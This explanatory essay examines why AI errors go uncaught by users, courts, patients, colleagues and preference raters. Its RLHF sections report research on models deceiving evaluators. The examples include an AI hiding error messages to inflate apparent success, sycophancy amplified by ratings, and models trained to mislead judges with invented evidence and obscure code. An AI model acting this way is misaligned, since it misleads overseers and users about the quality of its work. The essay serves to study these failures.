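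Experts often recognise errors by comparing a result with what they expected to see. If an agent's model predicts staff departures with more than 90% accuracy, someone who has tried to predict human behaviour before will think the figure looks too good to be true, and so has a reason to find out how the agent defined a departure. A novice has no reason to be surprised by the figure and is likely to see it as a success.

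Some errors are hard for experts too. Ma and colleagues also gave their participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. Of the participants, 70% objected to the exclusion of people who did not use a certain tool, a decision that anyone could find in the text. But nobody noticed that the analysis explained what a negative relationship would mean after reporting correlations of about −0.005, which means practically no relationship. To spot this mistake, the participants needed to compare the explanation with the figures, but they didn't need advanced statistics.

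Tests can sometimes replace expertise, because they can show that something is wrong even when the user wouldn't recognise it. If a program crashes or a test fails, a lawyer can see this as easily as a software engineer. That may be one reason people outside software do almost as well with a coding agent as people in it. But a test only detects the kinds of failure it was designed for. Data scientists normally test a predictive model on people whose data they did not use to train it, but a model with label leakage would pass this test easily, because the agent labelled those people with the same circular rule. A better test would be to remove the measurements that went into the label and see whether the model can still predict it. An AI agent can do this in a few minutes, but a user has to suspect the problem before they think of asking for the test.

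## Who catches the error when the user does not

An error that the user misses goes on to whoever receives the work next, such as a judge, pharmacist, patient or colleague. That person may be better at spotting it than the user was, but they didn't choose the task and may not know that AI was involved. Sometimes nobody else receives the work, and the error goes uncorrected.

### Invented cases in court

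Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent decisions that look real. In the best-known example, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases worldwide, which had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

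Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the database's 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. The split was similar a year earlier, when Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted 160 and 114.

A lawyer can usually look up whether a case exists in a few minutes, so inability to check can't explain most of the invented cases that lawyers cited. They could have recognised the errors but didn't check the citations. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in these incidents had 25 lawyers or fewer, and that half were solo practices. These lawyers may be short of time and support, and a solo lawyer has no partner to read a draft. But small firms may also file a large share of all court documents, so they are not necessarily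 more careless than big ones.

People without legal training can look up a case too, and Hicks points to free tools for doing so, but it is harder for them to tell whether a real case supports their argument. This difficulty matters more as the errors change. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court's observation that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law, which somebody who only looks up case names will miss.

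### How two invented cases got into a court order

A dispute over a dog called Kyra shows how far a citation to an invented case can get through the courts. The State Bar of California's training materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, reproduce the appeal court's March 2026 opinion.

Joan Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog, which lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's cousin, a lawyer, represented her for free. In a written statement to the court, Munoz cited a nonexistent 1984 decision, *Marriage of Twigg*, which supposedly required courts to consider the emotional well-being of the people involved. She had found it in a Reddit article by a blogger who was not a lawyer, and nobody established whether the blogger had used AI. Her cousin also cited an invented 1995 decision, which appeared to the appeal court to have come from AI.

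Torres's lawyer replied to Munoz's statement without noticing that *Twigg* was fictitious. After a hearing in September 2024, the court commissioner denied Torres's request and told his lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer's draft relied on both invented cases, and the commissioner approved it. Torres appealed, but his side didn't point out that the cases were invented until at least eleven months after the hearing. Munoz's cousin then insisted that both were real and supplied more made-up details about *Twigg*, before admitting that it did not exist. She later conceded that she might have gotten false information about the cases from AI tools.

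The appeal court held that the commissioner was wrong to rely on invented cases, but it left the order in place because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and had not objected in time. It also fined Munoz's cousin $5,000, as the ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases* reports. The commissioner might have reached the same decision under real law, so we can't tell whether Torres lost time with the dog because of the invented cases. They did create a good deal of work for both sides and the court.

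Four people, three of them with legal training, had a chance to look up *Twigg* before the order took effect. Readers of the same document often rely on one another, so four readers give less protection than they would if each decided independently whether to check. Munoz's cousin said she had assumed that the citations in the court's official record had "already been vetted". If everyone assumes that an earlier reader has checked, adding readers makes no difference. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) uses its title phrase for the way fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

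Even a warning may not be enough. *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law* (Atkins, 2026) describes another Californian case, in which a trial judge copied a party's invented citations into her ruling although someone had already alerted her to the mistakes. The ruling favoured a man accused of abusing his son, and an appeal court reversed it in May 2026. Correcting the error took an appeal, when the judge could have done it by deleting a few lines.

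### Counting only the errors that somebody caught

We can't use Charlotin's database to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material. A case usually enters it only after someone has noticed the problem and a court has discussed it in a decision, and Charlotin notes that the database does not track fake citations beyond those cases. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI either, so both numbers needed for an error rate are missing.

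The number of filings that might contain such errors is large. People representing themselves brought 41,490 federal civil suits in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder. A study described by FindLaw found signs of AI use in 18% of a sample of complaints from 2026. If that share applied to all 41,490 suits, about 7,500 complaints a year would involve AI in the federal courts alone, more than eight times the number of self-represented American cases in the database. Many of those complaints may cite only real cases, or none, and software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. Even so, many errors may have gone unrecorded.

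People who follow the subject disagree about how common these errors are. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) argues that errors are probably far more common than reports suggest, since nearly 70% of the lawyers it surveyed used AI for legal research. Charlotin's count can't settle this, for the same reason that a low complaint rate doesn't show that an AI is accurate.

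The count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI, which is plausible, but some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, while only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries seem to have been older decisions. Courts may also be missing more of the errors that remain. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that newer models cite more cases per document and less familiar ones, which can take longer to verify.

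Opposing lawyers and courts do much of this checking. Some courts now try to shift the work, or its cost, back to the people who file. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require that filings include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). After a self-represented couple relied on invented authorities, a California appeals court ordered them in August to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

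The threat of a penalty should work better on a lawyer who can check a brief but neglects to than on someone who doesn't know what to check. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a software engineering manager at Google who sued without a lawyer called AI "a game changer" for people with no legal training. Someone who would otherwise have to give up a claim may think even an unreliable brief is worth filing, but the opponent still has to pay a lawyer to answer it.

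Courts are an unusually good place to catch errors, because each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes and often has a lawyer to do it. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit, the tenant will probably drop the matter before it reaches court. Even a landlord who knows better has no reason to correct the mistake.

### Medical advice at home

People asking for medical advice may also fail to benefit from an AI that knows the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what condition might be responsible and what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control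 group that could use their usual methods, such as a search engine.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% comes partly from the conversation. The researchers gave the models the full description when testing them alone, but participants often left out important details. When a model did mention a relevant condition, participants did not always pick it out from the other suggestions. A doctor using the same chatbot would know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to dismiss.

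A participant could fail by asking badly or by ignoring good advice, so the study measures more than the ability to catch errors. The participants were also only imagining an illness, and people in pain may describe their symptoms more fully. The models are now old, and a newer one that asked better questions might close much of the gap. We couldn't find out by testing the new model alone, because the old ones also identified conditions well when tested alone.

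Bean and colleagues could find the participants' mistakes because doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance. At home, who finds a mistake depends on whether the advice was too cautious or not cautious enough. If a chatbot sends someone with a harmless headache to hospital, a doctor will probably correct the mistake the same day, though the visit will have been unnecessary. If it tells someone with a dangerous headache to rest, no professional sees them until they get worse or change their mind. Hospital staff who judged chatbots by the patients who arrive could therefore conclude that chatbots were mainly too cautious.

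Lay readers do not seem to notice when written medical advice is poor. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), they rated answers from doctors and from AI without knowing which was which. Even the AI answers that the researchers had classed as low-accuracy scored slightly higher on average than the doctors' answers, although the difference could be due to chance. Readers were also willing to act on the inaccurate advice. Some of the ratings may reflect a thorough or friendly style, which readers can judge, but readers also rated the answers' validity, which most of them were not able to assess.

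People show a similar preference with legal advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people, in which those who didn't know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. The experiments did not test whether this preference was a mistake, and the model's advice may have been just as good. They do suggest that the way the answers read would do little to help a client choose between a lawyer's answer and a wrong one from a chatbot.

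### Translations that neither side can check

A doctor sending a patient home from an emergency department may need software to translate written instructions into Chinese. The doctor can't read the translation, and the patient can read it but doesn't know what the doctor meant, so neither can check it alone. If the Chinese is clear and fluent but gives the wrong dose, the patient has no reason to question it.

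*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) measured how often such translations go wrong. Bilingual reviewers checked translations of 100 sets of real instructions sentence by sentence. The software translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Mistakes that could have caused significant harm appeared in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. Translation software has improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to today's error rate, but they show that the risk can be four times as high in one language as in another when the doctor can read neither.

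Two kinds of tool can help the doctor. Quality estimation uses a model to predict how good a translation is without comparing it to a correct version. Back-translation uses a machine to translate the text back into the original language so the doctor can compare it with what they wrote. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested both with doctors who had to decide whether to show a Chinese translation to a patient. Quality estimates helped doctors rely on good translations and reject bad ones. Back-translation helped them find more of the clinically harmful errors, many of which the quality estimates missed.

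A likely reason is that back-translation lets doctors use what they know. A quality score counts a clumsy phrase and a wrong dose alike as wording problems, but a doctor who reads "take four tablets" where they wrote "take one" can see that this error matters. The method can still hide a real error or suggest a false one. Suppose a doctor writes "hold the medication", meaning stop taking it. If the software translates this as an instruction to keep the medication and then turns it back into "hold", the doctor will see nothing wrong. The back-translation can also contain a mistake when the translation itself was fine.

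A professional interpreter knows both languages, though not necessarily the medicine, and can ask the doctor about anything unclear. When software translates the doctor's instructions instead, the first sign of an error may be that the patient comes back sicker. Staff might then conclude that the patient had ignored the instructions, and the software would go on making the same mistake.

### Work passed to colleagues

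At work, the next reader is often a colleague. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Rosen Kellerman and colleagues (2025) define "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated spending almost two hours dealing with each instance.

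If a sender saves an hour by using AI and the recipient then loses two, the firm is an hour worse off while the sender believes AI has made them faster. A survey of how much time people say AI saves them would count the hour saved but miss the two hours lost unless it also included recipients.

These figures depend on recipients correctly guessing that a colleague used AI, and people may be quick to blame AI for work they dislike. Vague reports were common long before chatbots, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. It also counts only the poor work that recipients recognised.

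Specialists can end up reviewing work they would once have done themselves. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, followed a technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. Product managers and designers began writing code with AI, and engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting that code and coaching the colleagues who had produced it. Much of this help was informal, so a manager would have had trouble seeing it. A study of one company can't show how common this is. It also doesn't show whether the firm gained or lost overall, and some of the new code may well have been worth the engineers' time.

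In the earlier example, 4% of the expert's answers and 18% of the novice's contained undetected errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in the work they examine would reduce these figures to 0.8% and 3.6%. If novices submit so much work that the reviewer has time to examine only half of it, the reviewer would catch 40% of the errors, and 10.8% of the novices' answers would still be wrong and undetected. That is three times as many as when the same reviewer examines everything. The real figure could be higher, because the errors left after the user's own check are likely to be harder to see.

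A reviewer may also lack knowledge that only the person who set the task has. An engineer can tell whether a designer's code is secure, but may not know which customers it was supposed to exclude. Before AI, the engineer would probably have asked about this while writing the code. If the designer never thought to mention it to the AI, both the designer and the engineer may miss the omission until a customer complains.

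Whoever finds the error also has to tell someone who can act on it. An engineer who repairs a colleague's code without saying so leaves the colleague thinking the AI got it right, and a pharmacist who corrects a dose may never learn that it came from a chatbot. In either case, the user may already have clicked thumbs-up, and nobody goes back to change the rating.

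## How ratings go wrong when the rater cannot see the error

A thumbs-up on a wrong answer can be used in training, which makes the model slightly more likely to give similar answers. Many such ratings may cancel out or train the model to favor wrong answers, depending on why the raters made the mistake.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a model gives two answers to the same request. Answer A is right but plain, and answer B is wrong but convincing. A rater chooses one of them, and the developer fits a reward model to many such choices. The formula given earlier for linking its scores to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

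P(A over B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probability.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If many people compare A with B and a fraction *p* of them choose A, the best-fitting difference between A's score and B's is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), whichever answer is correct.

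Suppose raters who notice the error in B always choose A, and those who miss it choose A 30% of the time. If a fraction *d* of raters notice the error, A wins with probability *d* + 0.3(1 − *d*).

| Detection rate (*d*) | A (right) wins | Fitted difference, *r*_A − *r*_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 86% | 1.8 |
| 0.29 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 37% | −0.5 |

If fewer than about 29% of raters notice the error, the wrong answer gets the higher score. This threshold depends on how convincing the wrong answer is. It rises to 44% if only 10% of the raters who miss the error choose the correct answer. If those raters find the two answers equally good, the correct answer wins as long as anybody notices the error.

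### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

More ratings help if the raters who miss the error choose at random. With a detection rate of 0.1, each rater would then have a 55% chance of choosing A. A would have a majority in about 84% of groups of 101 ratings and in almost every group of 1,001.

If those raters favour the convincing answer, as in the table, more ratings make the result worse. At the same detection rate, B wins a majority in about 82% of groups of 11 ratings and more than 99% of groups of 101. As ratings are added, the fitted difference converges to −0.5. Developers seldom ask 101 people about the same two answers, but training a reward model on many similar pairs has much the same effect.

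Reward models work well despite random mistakes in their labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used random noise that changed a third of the labels in a simulation with 300,000 comparisons. It found nearly the same pattern of results as with clean labels, though it suggests that noisy labels require more data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and then tested the reward models on pairs with a known better answer. The models chose that answer about 80% of the time when a quarter of the labels were random and 76% when half were, compared with 50% for guessing. These experiments can't show what happens when raters share a mistake, because the researchers added the errors at random.

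*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to distinguish two kinds of rating error. Errors that are independent and centred on a stable preference tend to average out, but a persistent shift in one direction can remain however many ratings are averaged, even if no rater influences another. The paper is about raters under stress and has no new rating data, but its argument applies equally to an error that most raters miss.

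Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, even with unlimited data, whether answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher or lower on average than corrections depends on which of the two the raters tend to favor. They then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrections. Raters who missed the mistake could have caused this, but so could raters who noticed it and still preferred a supportive reply.

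An average can also hide the most convincing errors. Suppose raters compare a correct answer, A, with four wrong ones. They prefer three of the wrong answers to A by 60 to 40, but prefer A to the fourth by 95 to 5. The wrong answers score lower than A on average, because the one lopsided vote outweighs the three close ones. But three of them still score higher than A, and training pushes the model towards the answers with the highest scores.

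### Why good ratings on one topic may not help another

A reward model uses the request as well as the answer to produce a score, so it can learn to score correct answers higher on one topic and convincing ones higher on another. Suppose programmers supply 9,000 ratings of answers about code, with a detection rate of 0.8, and patients supply 1,000 ratings of answers about medicines, with a detection rate of 0.1. If each rating compares a right answer with a convincing wrong one, as before, the right answer wins 81% of the time overall. A reward model that ignored the topic would learn to score right answers higher on both topics, but one that took the topic into account would learn that right answers win 86% of the time on code and 37% on medicines, and would score the wrong answers about medicines higher.

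The developer might not notice, because the usual test of a reward model is whether it predicts ratings it was not trained on. New ratings from similar patients would also favor the wrong answers, so the model would pass the test.

Accurate ratings of code could still help a reward model judge answers about medicines if they teach it something general, such as to give lower scores to confident claims that contradict themselves. But *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, found it important to apply each reward model to the kind of request it was trained on, which suggests that developers can't count on such help.

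A minority of good raters would be enough if they rated the same requests as everyone else. In the example, right answers about medicines would win if about 27% of the ratings came from people with a detection rate of 0.8. But doctors and patients ask different questions. Few cardiologists need to ask whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, so if users rate answers to their own questions, most ratings of answers to that one will come from patients.

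Researchers disagree about whether people should rate answers to their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call users the best experts for judging such answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this arrangement makes bias worse, because a user with a mistaken belief will tend to choose the answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater may not. The best rater probably depends on the request. Someone who asks for a wedding toast knows better than a stranger whether it suits the couple, but someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous usually can't judge the answer.

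Cai and Li worry mainly about careless users. In their model, a user's choices fall between those of the general population and random guesses, and more attentive users choose more like the population. To find careless users, they show each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and discard ratings from people who seem to choose at random. But a conscientious user who can't judge the content may still prefer the stronger model because it writes better. That user would pass the filter and still choose the stronger model's answer when it was well written but wrong.

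### Who rates, and on what

Developers can get ratings from several sources, which differ in who rates and in what the ratings leave out.

| Source | Who rates | Which tasks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Contractors who follow guidelines | Those the developer assigns | Often, knowledge of the subject and of what the user needed |
| Specialist raters | People with a relevant degree, job or language | Assigned tasks in their broad field | Knowledge of narrower topics, and fields with no specialists |
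| Thumbs and emoji reactions | The few users who click | Whatever those users asked about | Everyone who doesn't click, and errors that users miss |
| Signals read from conversations | Users, as interpreted by a model | Conversations that continue after an answer | Users who leave, and errors that users miss |

Developers could send each task to a paid rater who understands it, but they don't always. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that contractors who rated Gemini's answers could once skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that new guidelines in December 2024 told them not to skip requests that required specialised knowledge. Both accounts rely on the news site TechCrunch, which had seen the guidelines.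 Companies also use ratings to measure how well a model works, so Google may not have used these ratings to train Gemini.

Other developers recruit specialists. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of about 40,000 comparisons, the chipmaker NVIDIA required raters to have relevant degrees for science and mathematics questions, and software engineering experience for code. Raters could search the internet but could not use language models. But a degree is only a rough guide to whether someone has the expertise a task needs, since a chemist may know little about a drug's side effects.

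Three to five people rated each comparison. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped comparisons on which even those three disagreed widely. This removes careless ratings but could also remove the most valuable one. If three raters slightly prefer a convincing wrong answer and a fourth notices the error and strongly prefers the correct answer, the fourth rating is dropped.

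User ratings cost AI developers almost nothing, but users seldom give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant. Over nine weeks, they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. If users who click differ from those who don't, even millions of ratings will not represent users as a whole.

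Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts and counted every answer without one as a negative example. A correct answer about tax that got no heart therefore counted against similar answers. Hearts were most common in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and users often gave them at the end of a pleasant exchange. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a 0.95 correlation with changes in how many hearts users gave. A reward model can therefore predict approval very well without measuring whether an answer is right. Han and colleagues combined theirs with other reward models for helpfulness and safety.

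*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether users reward errors they miss. It used a model to label more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average when the conversation suggested that the user had come to believe something false because of Claude. It was well below average when the conversation suggested that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and many of those users said they regretted it. We would expect this if people mark down only the harm they notice. However, the ratings came from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply.

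What users write next, such as "that's wrong" or a rephrased request, can also serve as feedback. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. They acknowledge that users may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly incorrect. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) closely read 108 conversations for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative. The model they used to detect feedback found only 36% of the messages that contained it.

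Praise was a poor guide. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, much of the praise came from users who had persuaded the model to break its rules. Criticism is more informative when users explain what is wrong, but they can explain only the mistakes they recognise. Training on the content of criticism improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

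### What developers disclose

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the problem in check. The company's first post about the incident, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), presents thumbs ratings as part of how it trains its models in general.

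Neither account gives the weight of the thumbs signal or identifies the subjects the ratings covered. To estimate the risk described here, an outsider would need to know both, and how often raters could tell right answers from wrong ones on each subject. Meta disclosed more about the weights in its experiments, which were 0.1 or 0.3 for the heart signal, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, write that human feedback remains central to training but that developers often add artificial examples based on written principles. They tested a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial requests that invited Claude to confirm a doubtful claim or make a personal decision for the user. Users had appeared to like replies that did so, but choosing the answers the reward model scored highest made such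 replies neither much more nor much less common.

### Whether experts agree with one another

Experts do not always agree with one another more than careful non-experts do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared people who sorted texts into categories. On texts that language models labelled consistently, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time. Attentive non-experts did about as well, while crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, agreed less than either group. On texts that the models labelled differently, agreement among experts fell to 60%, and agreement among attentive non-experts fell similarly. Care may therefore matter as much as expertise for this kind of work, but sorting a text is different from spotting a false claim in it.

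Experts can also disagree about what makes an answer good. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their agreement was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed what the user had said, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so few replies, the true figure for endorsement could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

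People do not even agree reliably with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and favored the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (74%) than slightly better (59%). Much of this inconsistency presumably averages out.

Agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right. In the earlier example, two raters with a detection rate of 0.8 would make the same choice 76% of the time. Suppose instead that the detection rate is 0.1, and that only 5% of raters who miss the error choose the right answer because the wrong one is so convincing. Two such raters would agree 75% of the time, usually on the wrong answer. A developer who checked only for agreement would judge the two groups almost equally reliable. To tell them apart, somebody has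 to establish the right answers and check which group chooses them.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The formal theory of this problem begins with *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). In its model, an evaluator compares two courses of action by an AI but sees only part of each, such as a log. The evaluator infers what probably happened in each case and estimates how good that would be, giving values *g*₁ and *g*₂. The evaluator then chooses the first with probability σ(β(*g*₁ − *g*₂)), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses whatever seems better. This is the Bradley–Terry model with estimated value in place of real value.

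Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same log and comparisons are unlimited, ordinary RLHF favours whatever behaviour has the highest apparent value. If that is not the best behaviour, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with the best one. In deceptive inflation, the AI's work looks better and the evaluator overestimates it by more. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the work by less, but the work is worse because the AI gives something up to make a good impression.

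One of their examples is an AI that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the evaluator values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6, and an installation the AI never attempted at 0 (all invented numbers). If the log doesn't mention the installation, the AI may have hidden a failure or never attempted it. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values that log at −0.6, so they prefer it to a log that shows an error, which they value at −5. They would prefer the log with the error only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

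An evaluator's suspicion can also distort ratings. For example, a successful installation normally produces no message. An evaluator who takes the lack of a message to mean that the AI skipped the step will reward the AI for producing a long log, even though they would rather not read one.

Lang's evaluator lacks information, whereas a rater may see the whole answer and not understand it. The mathematics covers both cases because it allows the evaluator to believe anything about what happened. The designer who received a notebook of code they could not judge was in much the same position as someone who saw only a short log.

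A developer who knew what evaluators believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, and the AI learned the best behaviour in three, once by luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were consistent with more than one set of values, and even unlimited data could not show which set was true.

The example of answers A and B has the same difficulty. Suppose a developer knows that the detection rate is 0.1 and sees that 37% of raters choose A. This fits the original case, in which A is right and 30% of the people who miss B's error choose A. It fits equally well if B is right and 59% of the people who miss an error in A choose B. To tell which answer is right, the developer would also have to know how convincing each answer is to people who can't see what is wrong with it, or find somebody who can check.

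*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes the requirement to know evaluators' beliefs exactly. A broader model of those beliefs can be enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true beliefs allow. The developer still has to learn something about what evaluators thought had happened when they gave their rating, which a thumbs-up doesn't record.

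## What models learn from people who cannot judge them

If raters prefer convincing wrong answers, training on their ratings should make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of this with human judges.

The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people used to close reading, such as teachers and editors, and they had three minutes per answer. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

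Wen and colleagues then trained both models, which were small even for 2024. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different models. For programming they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the puzzle's two easiest tests. Judges in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests, so this reward matched their checking fairly well.

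| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar questions | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were barely more accurate than before. If we count "unsure" as noticing an error, the share of errors the judges noticed fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward and from 53% to 30% with the second. In programming it fell from 70% to 52%. A developer who collects new ratings after each round of training could therefore get worse ratings every time, even from the same people.

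The trained reading model invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently than the untrained one, which sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first test. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't just being lazy.

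When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose and the models misled the judges far less. Most of the problem seems to have come from the flawed rewards rather than from training in general.

### A dispute over the reading experiment

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, too long for anyone to read carefully in three minutes. The judges lacked time more than knowledge, so they were more like hurried users than users who could never have checked the answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare judges of different ability.

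Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the model received only the start of each passage during training. In about 86–88% of cases, this wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward models received no passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

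They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. This is encouraging for RLHF because a reward model trained on votes from the general public made another model more accurate once both could see the evidence.

But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judging, so we don't know how convincing the newer model's remaining mistakes were. They also tested the newer model with the passages cut again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. Because they define reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) as reward rising while accuracy falls, they concluded that it had disappeared. Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that approval rises while accuracy stays flat.

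The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the puzzles and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

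In the reply, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. Their paper doesn't mention this, and few developers would intentionally train a model on questions it can't answer. The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence of what can happen when ratings contain almost no information about whether an answer is right, as may be the case when a patient rates advice about a drug.

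### How a slight preference grows

A reward model's slight bias towards wrong answers can have a small or large effect on behaviour, depending on how hard the developer trains for a high score. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

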